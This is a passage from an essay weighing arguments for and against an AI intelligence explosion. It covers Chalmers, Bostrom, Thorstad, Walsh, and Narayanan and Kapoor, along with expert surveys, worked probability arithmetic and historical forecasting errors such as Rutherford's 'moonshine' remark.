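Most doubts about a runaway concern the third premise. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of machine and for enough generations.

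Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion." He supposes that chip speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends within four years. Physical limits would stop the process early, but he thinks it could get far beyond human speed first.

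Chalmers later answered his commentators in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*. He said he was disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since his argument may depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that ever-smaller improvements add up to a limited total. Chalmers replied that he had defined a new generation as one that improves by at least a fixed amount. That definition excludes such shrinking gains, but it leaves open whether there will always be another generation.

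Chalmers relays a parody of the intelligence explosion argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could do the same, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better than her colleagues does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better than theirs, and the limits of the brain would eventually stop the improvement. Chalmers suggests that AI design may differ on both points, but he admits that he has no conclusive argument.

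### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. The rate at which intelligence grows is, by definition, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so the dispute is over how these two quantities change as the system improves.

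According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he expects the effort put into improving an AI to rise steeply after the "crossover", the point at which much of that effort comes from the AI itself. If a system that is twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. To get hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity in 18 months, Bostrom also needs recalcitrance to fall as 1/I, where I is intelligence. The rate of change is then proportional to I divided by 1/I, which is I².

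To show how recalcitrance could fall that way, he appeals to the history of computing. He supposes that systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, about as fast as chips and software have improved. Each period then adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit of capacity falls in proportion to 1/I.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that neither philosopher has given enough evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. He thinks it is extraordinary to claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence, so its defenders must give "many excellent reasons" rather than a few suggestive ones.

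He calls the growth assumptions "undersupported" rather than false, and he says his objections do not show that a singularity is physically impossible. At one point he goes further and says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". But his arguments support only the weaker conclusion that nobody should be confident of a runaway on the present evidence.

That is a fair demand to make of someone who is certain, but it's less helpful for deciding how unlikely a runaway is, because the starting probability depends on the comparison. The forecast looks absurd next to two centuries of economic growth, but less so next to the past three years of AI. Low starting probabilities have also misled careful people. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical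 Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Still, winning a gold medal is a much smaller feat than setting off an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

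Chalmers's 2010 paper shows how he can avoid the second objection by dropping intelligence from the argument. He then needs some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Later computers do write programs, but getting to that point took seventy years and an enormous number of people. The first objection is more serious, and Chalmers's example doesn't answer it.

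Bostrom offers more cases than Chalmers does. Programmers could simplify a simulated brain so that it ran faster, give a new AI the whole Library of Congress to read, or move it to more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough for an explosion. In a comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reader points out that gains from unread text and unused hardware happen only once, and that developers will probably have used them up before a system reaches human level. Current methods support this, since pretraining takes in a large part of the internet at the start, when the network is still far below human ability.

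Bostrom also suggests that only one clever insight may be missing. Thorstad objects that this restates the hope without giving reasons for it. Byrnes has since offered some reasons based on the brain, but nobody has found the insight.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The fish near the surface go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research.

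Replacing human researchers with AI would not stop new ideas from becoming harder to find, because the difficulty lies in the problems. Even small declines in research productivity add up to large ones over many rounds. Declining productivity is the best supported of Thorstad's reasons, and several economists and forecasters who take explosive growth seriously accept it and include it in their models.

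They can accept it because the supply of research could still grow faster than the difficulty. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort comes to only 14 percent more for each doubling. Companies had to recruit people to do that research. If AI systems running on the chips did it instead, each doubling could support about twice as many researchers, far more than the 14 percent increase needed. This calculation ignores the years it takes to build a chip factory, and other fields may behave more like drug discovery.

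The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's objections to Bostrom. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, but Bostrom measures recalcitrance by the effort needed for each unit gained. A doubling in 2014 took eighteen times the effort of a doubling in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors per chip. If progress is measured in transistors, recalcitrance still fell steeply, and growth would still be hyperbolic. Thorstad's much more damaging objection is that doubling a computer's transistors does not double its intelligence.

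### Hardware and intelligence

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad asks what "intelligent" could mean here, and why an increase in it would bring a matching increase in the ability to design AI.

He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil. In all five, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only roughly linearly. Altman's formula, in which intelligence is the logarithm of resources, implies the same relationship. If each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before, resources have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

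A defender can answer that the steps look equal because of the scale. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in a long match between them. Each equal step in rating therefore multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential curve in odds. Chalmers concedes that a change of scale can make his own argument fail. The skeptic Toby Walsh also observes, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, that exponential growth becomes linear if one measures intelligence by its logarithm.

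Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. A year after his paper came out, METR published one that partly meets this challenge: the time horizon, or the length of the tasks a system can finish. But the money and computation behind the trend also grew exponentially, so longer horizons don't show that returns have stopped diminishing. A system that can finish tasks twice as long also won't necessarily design its successor twice as well.

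### Bottlenecks and ceilings

Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and leaves the other tenth unchanged, the job still takes a tenth of its original time, and only speeding up the slow part can shorten it further. Improving AI involves many slow parts, including mining, building factories and generating electricity.

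Thorstad overstates his result when he writes in his summary that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. His explanation shows only that a bottleneck would slow one down. A tenfold increase in research speed would still be a large change. People also work around bottlenecks. A team with too few chips can run smaller experiments or think longer before each one, although it eventually has to train the new model.

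Physical limits are harder to work around. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide, and packing them more tightly produces heat that engineers struggle to remove. Everyone in the debate accepts that growth has to stop somewhere, but they disagree about where. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. Walsh replies that we have just as little reason to assume the maximum is far above us. Chalmers has the stronger argument, because a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data center does not.

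The physicist Theodore Modis, whom Thorstad cites, has long argued that forecasters mistake the first part of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve, or logistic curve, follows the equation

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K)

where K is the ceiling. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The bracket shrinks as I approaches K, and growth stops.

Extrapolating from fast growth can produce badly wrong predictions, as it did for world population. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations expects growth to end this century. The historian Henry Adams made a similar mistake with technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts him as a forerunner of the singularity movement.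 In 1909, he extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

These cases show that accelerating growth can end, but not when AI's will. The formula gives a growth rate 1 percent lower with a ceiling at a hundred times the present level than with no ceiling, and 0.01 percent lower with a ceiling at ten thousand times. No existing test of AI could detect either difference. Growth that levels off at ten thousand times human ability would also count as a singularity by any definition in use.

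Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks the next technology takes over as the old one levels off, so that progress as a whole is "a cascade of S-curves" and stays exponential. AI has some history of this, as reinforcement learning brought large gains while pretraining loss was falling slowly. But the pattern continues only if somebody keeps finding a successor, and past successes don't guarantee the next one. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and forward to intelligence saturating the universe, which goes far beyond any evidence about chips.

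### Walsh's other objections

Like Thorstad, Walsh does not argue that AI will fail. About ten years ago, he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He thinks people may have to "painfully" program much of that intelligence themselves, rather than get it from a runaway.

Several of his objections overlap with Thorstad's. Like McDermott, he notes that shrinking improvements add up to a limited total. He also borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for each further advance.

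Walsh considers the "meta-intelligence" objection one of his strongest. The objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to learn. People can get better at chess by practicing, but hardly anyone gets much better at learning in general. Likewise, Walsh wrote, deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, and every advance in the algorithms had come from human effort.

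Walsh's argument was a good reply to Chalmers's claim that developers could soon extend whatever method produced the first AI, but it is weaker now. Current models write and test much of the code used to build their successors, and METR has concluded that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Walsh could still say that the models mostly do engineering, and that speeding up engineering is different from discovering a better way to learn. But a runaway might not need such a discovery if enough small improvements to the existing method add up.

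He also objects to the speed explosion, arguing that a dog that thinks a thousand times faster still won't play chess. Chalmers's answer concerns machines that already have human ability. He argues that a machine that could do in a second what hundreds of brilliant Manhattan Project scientists did over several years would be far beyond any person, even if none of its individual thoughts were cleverer than theirs. His argument is persuasive for work that consists of thinking, but the Manhattan Project also had to produce plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have produced it in a second.

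Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. Intelligence ranges widely, from cockroach to mouse to human, and he sees nothing obvious that changes at the human level. That level could still matter for a runaway, even if it isn't special in nature, because people do AI research now. A machine that can replace them adds to the supply of researchers, while one that falls slightly short still needs people to finish the work.

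### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their doubts about a runaway on how inventions spread. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions shape AI and adapt to it, as they did with earlier technologies. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

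Some skeptics of a runaway distinguish new methods, such as a better way to train a model, from useful products and from adoption, in which people change how they work. Each moves at its own pace. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the labor. In medicine and other fields where errors can kill, companies also have to test a product in real use. Outside researchers found that one program hospitals used to predict sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. More intelligence in the laboratory does not remove the need for such tests.

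The essay gives good reasons to expect a delay between a breakthrough and its effects on the economy. Those reasons apply less directly to an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, without redesigning a factory or waiting for a regulator. They might develop several more generations of models in the time a hospital takes to test one system.

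Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that AI that does AI research might speed up the discovery of methods without limit. But they pointed out that developers already relied heavily on AI, and they thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a single decisive moment. They also argued that many abilities require experience in the world. A system may become excellent at training models and still have little idea how to run a company or treat a patient. Chalmers had earlier considered the possibility that programming ability would explode without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems, which he discussed under the name "correlation obstacles".

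In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, and agreed that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor had not changed their minds about what was likely, but the agreement shows that the dispute is more about whether and when such systems will exist than about what would happen if they suddenly did.

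### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to these doubts, calls his position "responsible AI scepticism" and says that Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker share it. According to Williams, a responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine could never reproduce.

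Such a skeptic doubts three forecasts: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterward. Williams points out that each forecast combines a direction with a speed and a scale. AI could take over more and more of its own development without the pace becoming explosive. It could surpass people in many fields and remain mediocre in others. He thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that believers may still be right about the direction.

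The distinction fits most of the arguments. AI could keep improving despite bottlenecks, harder problems and slow adoption, and Walsh expects superhuman machines. None of Thorstad's five reasons implies that AI will stop short of human intelligence.

The concession supports the case for a singularity less than it may seem, because a singularity is a claim about how fast and how far AI would improve. If AI improves itself but the gains run out after a single doubling, believers would be right that it could improve itself, but the result would not be a superintelligence of the kind Chalmers had in mind.

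Williams is more concerned with what people should do. He knows of no decisive argument against the faster forecasts, so he thinks skeptics have to admit the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Governments would have to prepare for some of the slower outcomes as well. Even if bottlenecks limited AI to making research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take only a year.

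## What the conditions in a skeptical claim do to it

People often summarize the doubts of LeCun, Marcus, Thorstad and others as "with current methods, there will be no singularity in the foreseeable future." This claim has two conditions, one about methods and one about time. Someone can accept it and still think a singularity is fairly likely, because researchers may find new methods or the foreseeable future may be short.

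A claim of the form "if X holds, Y will not happen" can be true whether X is nearly certain or very unlikely. Someone who hears that a match will go ahead if it stays dry hasn't learned how likely rain is.

### Two statements from 2016

In 2014 Stanford University began the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which will assess the field periodically. A panel of seventeen wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016). Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the panel examined eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect.

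*Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, a summary from November 2016, reports that the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel said that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that such machines were not "likely to be developed in the near future".

The qualifiers "imminent" and "near future" limit the claim to a short period without giving a date, though the title suggests 2030. The panel attached no condition about methods, so its denial for that period was broader than most later ones. The denial was also about machines with goals of their own, whereas a singularity depends on ability. Citing the report as an expert rejection of the singularity therefore applies its denial to a different subject and a longer period.

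Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist on the panel who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, conducted a survey the same year. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honored for long contributions to the field. The fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

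Etzioni presented the results as evidence that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them about danger. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell disputed his conclusion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes his description of 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5 percent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the horizon or ruled it out. But 75 percent expected it someday, and Dafoe and Russell point out that this could just as easily have been the headline. Russell, who considers the danger serious, had himself chosen "more than 25 years".

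A fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have had good reason to choose "more than 25 years", because that was more likely. The survey therefore can't show that the fellows thought an early arrival very unlikely. In his response, Etzioni wrote that "time will tell" and stood by the value of his data, but he apologized for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom.

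The Stanford panel and Etzioni limited their claims to a period of time but not to particular methods. The AAAI's 2025 survey covered "current AI approaches" but gave no date. None of them addresses the full skeptical claim, which limits both. Combining such results into one confident forecast mixes answers to different questions.

### Why a claim about methods leaves the probability open

Suppose a skeptic is right that present methods will almost certainly not lead to a singularity. The overall chance of one in the next 15 years still depends on whether researchers find something better in that time, and on what would happen if they did:

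P(S) = P(S | no new method) × P(no new method) + P(S | new method) × P(new method)

S stands for a singularity within 15 years, and the vertical bar means "given". A "new method" is a decisive method that researchers find within those 15 years and that falls outside the present combination of large networks, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools.

Say that the chance of a singularity is 2 percent without a new method and 30 percent with one, and that the chance of finding one is 40 percent. Then

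P(S) = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.012 + 0.12 = 0.132

or about 13 percent. If the chance of a new method is only 5 percent, the total is 0.019 + 0.015, or about 3 percent. Two people could agree about everything language models can and cannot do, and one could still think a singularity four times as likely as the other does.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophic risk, and the warning applies here. The example helps identify which inputs matter, but the 13 percent is not a forecast.

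In the example, new methods account for more than nine-tenths of the forecast total. If LeCun proved that language models have no chance, he would settle the debate over current methods, but the total would fall only from 13 to 12 percent.

Thorstad's arguments would lower the total much more. Harder problems and slow bottlenecks would limit AI research whatever its methods, so his objections lower both conditional probabilities. If they cut each to a third, the total drops to about 4 percent. Doubts about a runaway therefore support a low overall probability better than doubts about language models, unless the person doubting language models also expects nothing to replace them.

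The 40 percent figure comes from a simple model in which decisive breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady average of one every 30 years. The expected number in 15 years is 0.5, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, and the chance of at least one is about 39 percent.

Some critics think that several things are missing. Erden, for instance, lists three abilities that current systems lack. If a singularity needs three separate breakthroughs, the chance of getting them all in 15 years is

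1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 0.014

or 1.4 percent, because the terms in the bracket account for getting none, one or two. The total chance of a singularity then comes almost entirely from the 2 percent for current methods.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average time between them | Chance of enough within 15 years | Total chance of a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 39% | 13% |
| 2 | 30 years | 9% | 5% |
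| 3 | 30 years | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10 years | 19% | 7% |

The last row differs from the one above it only in how often breakthroughs come, and there is no agreed way to count them. Someone might list the spread of backpropagation (the algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters) in 1986, the first great success of deep networks on images in 2012, the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in 2024. That is roughly one a decade. Counting only changes as large as the move from handwritten rules to learning would give perhaps one in the field's history. The field also has far more researchers and money than it had in 1986, so it is probably wrong to assume a steady rate.

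When a first breakthrough occurs in the model within the 15 years, it comes after about seven years on average, leaving about eight to develop it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to go from unimpressive to superhuman much faster than that, so he would put the chance of a singularity, given such a method, well above 30 percent.

Even if language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, they may help researchers find a method that can. A skeptic who considers them a dead end but uses them every day to write experiments should therefore expect a new method somewhat sooner than they otherwise would.

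### What "current" refers to

A person who said in 2019 that "current methods" would not lead to human-level AI might have meant the methods of 2019, when the leading language model, GPT-2, only predicted text. Or they might have meant whatever methods developers are using when somebody repeats the claim.

If "current" means the methods of 2019, the claim is clear but hard to test. Developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools instead of enlarging GPT-2 until it stopped improving, and nobody is going to spend billions of dollars on an outdated design to find its limit. When a later system does something surprising, the skeptic can correctly reply that the claim was about an older kind of system.

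If "current" means whatever is in use at the time, the claim is hard to refute for a different reason. Each new technique becomes a current method once it works, and the claim then covers it too. A skeptic can make the same claim about GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-6, and only a singularity would refute it. The claim therefore rules out a singularity by any method within its period, although "with current methods" makes it sound modest.

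The worst case is a speaker who switches between the two meanings. After a surprising result, the speaker explains that the old claim was only about old methods, then makes the same claim about the new ones with the same confidence. Each reply is reasonable on its own. But a speaker who has revised the list of sufficient methods several times has learned something about how often such lists go out of date, and should raise their estimate of the chance of a new method accordingly.

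The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker of something similar. He writes that at each GPT level, beginning around GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander is describing an opponent's position, though. In the argument he quotes, Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This argument isn't specific to current methods, since it would apply as much to a brain-like machine as to a language model.

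Alexander's answer to the skeptical claim is imprecise in the same way. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. But "GPT" is a product name, so the series can continue whether or not current methods are enough. GPT-3 was a text predictor, GPT-6 is a far more complicated system, and OpenAI could give the name GPT-9 to something that works on principles nobody has discovered yet.

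Vinge avoided the problem by not specifying a method. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was more certain of a coming singularity than of the technical process behind it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". His claim is at least as hard to refute as the skeptic's, since the failure of any particular method would not disprove it.

A testable claim has to specify which parts of current methods will stay the same, an ability, and a date. One example is "By the end of 2030, no system whose parameters stay fixed during use will complete a six-month research project without human help." Sutskever's forecast comes close, but he does not disclose the missing principle.

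### How far ahead anyone can see

"The foreseeable future" can mean a fixed number of years. For Etzioni it meant 25 years from March 2016, so his period ends in March 2041. More than ten of those years have passed. Someone who said "not for 25 years" in 2016 and repeats it in 2026 has made a new forecast, which runs to 2051 and needs its own evidence.

It can also mean the period over which anyone can predict reliably. A driver in fog who can see 50 meters may truthfully report that there is no car in that stretch of road. This doesn't mean that the rest of the road is empty, and the report is less useful in thicker fog.

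For AI, the foreseeable future appears to be short. Cotra and Kokotajlo's team both revised their forecasts within months of making them. If AI can be reliably predicted only a year or two ahead, "no singularity in the foreseeable future" is probably true, but it rules out a singularity only for that year or two. Speakers and listeners usually take the claim to mean something stronger.

Some skeptics base their whole position on the difficulty of predicting the long-term future. Fisher and Severini distinguish "weak" from "strong" skeptics. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-term technology forecasts but disagree with believers about the rate of growth or the right model. Strong skeptics think nobody can make such forecasts meaningfully, or that people should concentrate on the next few years instead.

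Fisher and Severini's example of a weak skeptic is Modis, who makes forecasts and so risks being wrong. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of people. In the United States, they note, the rate has since reached about 92 percent and is still rising. It is difficult to estimate a ceiling from the early part of a curve even for a percentage, which must have one, and it is harder for AI, where the ceiling could be anywhere.

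The strong skeptics include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu. When Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on the economy in 2024, he deliberately stopped at ten years and expressed doubt about any longer forecast of its effect on research productivity. The limit is consistent with his doubt, but it makes his work less useful to people who deny a singularity. An intelligence explosion would depend on research productivity, and because Acemoglu doesn't forecast that beyond ten years, his estimate is not evidence for or against a singularity in 2045.

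The doubt therefore counts against confident denial as much as against confident prediction. Someone who says that long-range technology forecasts are worthless can't also rule out a singularity before 2050, since that is itself a long-range forecast. But giving up on forecasts doesn't make the chances fifty-fifty, and a strong skeptic can still agree with Thorstad that unprecedented events deserve a low starting probability. A low probability based mostly on ignorance should change quickly when evidence arrives, though, and it doesn't justify treating the event as impossible in the meantime.

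### Rutherford and the chain reaction

The best-known case of an expert denial that proved wrong is a remark by Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Dafoe and Russell cite it in arguing against Etzioni. They write that on September 11, 1933, Rutherford called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction.

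Rutherford's words were narrower than that. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the September 12 report of his talk in *The Times*. "We might in these processes obtain very much more energy than the proton supplied," he said, but on average he expected no gain "in this way". He called the method inefficient and said that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine".

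"These processes" were experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at light atoms. A proton that hits a lithium nucleus can split it and release more than twenty times the energy the proton carried. But the nucleus is tiny and its positive charge repels protons, so nearly all of them miss. The accelerator uses far more energy on the misses than the hits release. Rutherford was right about this, and it is still true today.

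The original included a qualifier in the sentences just before the moonshine remark, but the remark itself has none, and his audience could reasonably have taken it to cover every way of transforming atoms. Press accounts dropped the qualifier almost immediately. The Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a cable from London printed in New Zealand on September 13, reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy "to be moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, described such hopes in general as "the merest moonshine". Yet on the same page, the reporter was certain that future experiments would show the neutron to be "a very powerful weapon of research".

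Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by what he had read of the speech. By the usual account, he thought of a neutron chain reaction while waiting to cross a street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and 80 doublings would involve about 10^24 atoms. The reaction would spread by itself, so nobody would have to aim a proton at each nucleus.

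Szilard did not know which element would work. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and on December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. The reactor came nine years after the talk and required two breakthroughs, Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission. In the formula's terms, the chance of atomic power without a new method was practically zero, and a physicist who considered only that chance would have concluded that the overall chance was practically zero too.

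*Advent calendar #23* summarizes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release nuclear energy, but played down the possibility in public because he feared a terrible new weapon. Historians can't easily confirm such a motive. If Jenkin is right, though, the remark is a poor example of an expert failing to see ahead, because it shows how little a public statement may reveal about the speaker's private estimate. Executives and researchers who talk about AI today also have reasons to sound more or less certain than they are.

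### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. His 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" uses cases like this to argue that a breakthrough can seem decades away to the people who are about to make it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. Two years later, the brothers flew a machine they had built. In 1939, three years before he ran the first reactor, Fermi thought there was about a 90 percent chance that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

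The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects that nothing will make it similarly acceptable for everyone to say AGI is close until it is very late or too late.

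He also described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Programs were then getting 50 to 60 percent right, and the researcher was confident they wouldn't reach 80 or 90. The forecast was correct, but programs reached about 90 percent in mid-2019, only months after the two years ended.

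One of the essay's explanations applies to the phrase "with current methods". Yudkowsky writes that researchers judge a problem by how hard it would be with the tools they have, but the people who eventually solve it will have different tools. A specialist who has spent years struggling with today's systems can give excellent evidence about those systems, but much weaker evidence about what will exist in 15 years.

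Skeptics can reasonably answer that most things nobody can foresee don't arrive. People still quote Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, while few quote the physicists who correctly dismissed claims of cold fusion in 1989. Experts have also made the opposite mistake of expecting advances too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion plant supplies electricity today. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

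Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a member of the Stanford panel, raised a related objection in "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", also from 2017. He warned against arguments that give a future technology unlimited powers. He wrote that nobody can refute them because nobody can say what the technology would be unable to do. If AGI could be five years away despite the absence of warning signs, it could also be 500 years away.

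Yudkowsky said in the essay that he was not claiming AGI was imminent. Read that way, his argument is compatible with the skeptics' answer. He removes one reason for thinking that AGI must be far off, which is that experts can't see how to build it, but he gives no reason for thinking it is near. Anecdotes about famous mistakes can't provide a probability. To estimate one from history, someone would have to list every technology that experts once called distant, including those that never arrived, and count how many arrived sooner than predicted.

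### The believers' conditions

Believers attach conditions as well. Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters". According to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed. In *Superintelligence*, he added that his argument did not require people to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Fisher and Severini call people like him weak transformationalists, as opposed to strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who consider the outcome inevitable.

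People drop these conditions too when they retell a claim. They often quote Good as writing that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, but his sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The same arithmetic applies to believers as to skeptics. Suppose someone puts the chance of a singularity within 15 years at 60 percent if present trends hold and 5 percent if they don't, and gives the trends a 50 percent chance of holding. Their overall forecast is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 33 percent. If they report the 60 percent without the condition, they nearly double that forecast.

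"If trends hold" also combines five conditions. Power, chips, data and investment all have to keep growing, and nobody can deliberately stop the work. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 59 percent. They aren't independent, since a stock market crash would hurt investment, chip orders and power plant construction together. If all five always held or failed together, the chance would be 90 percent.

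Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster assumed, so his chances in the later stages should rise. The same applies to the table row that requires three breakthroughs. If the first two came quickly, that would be a reason to expect the third sooner.

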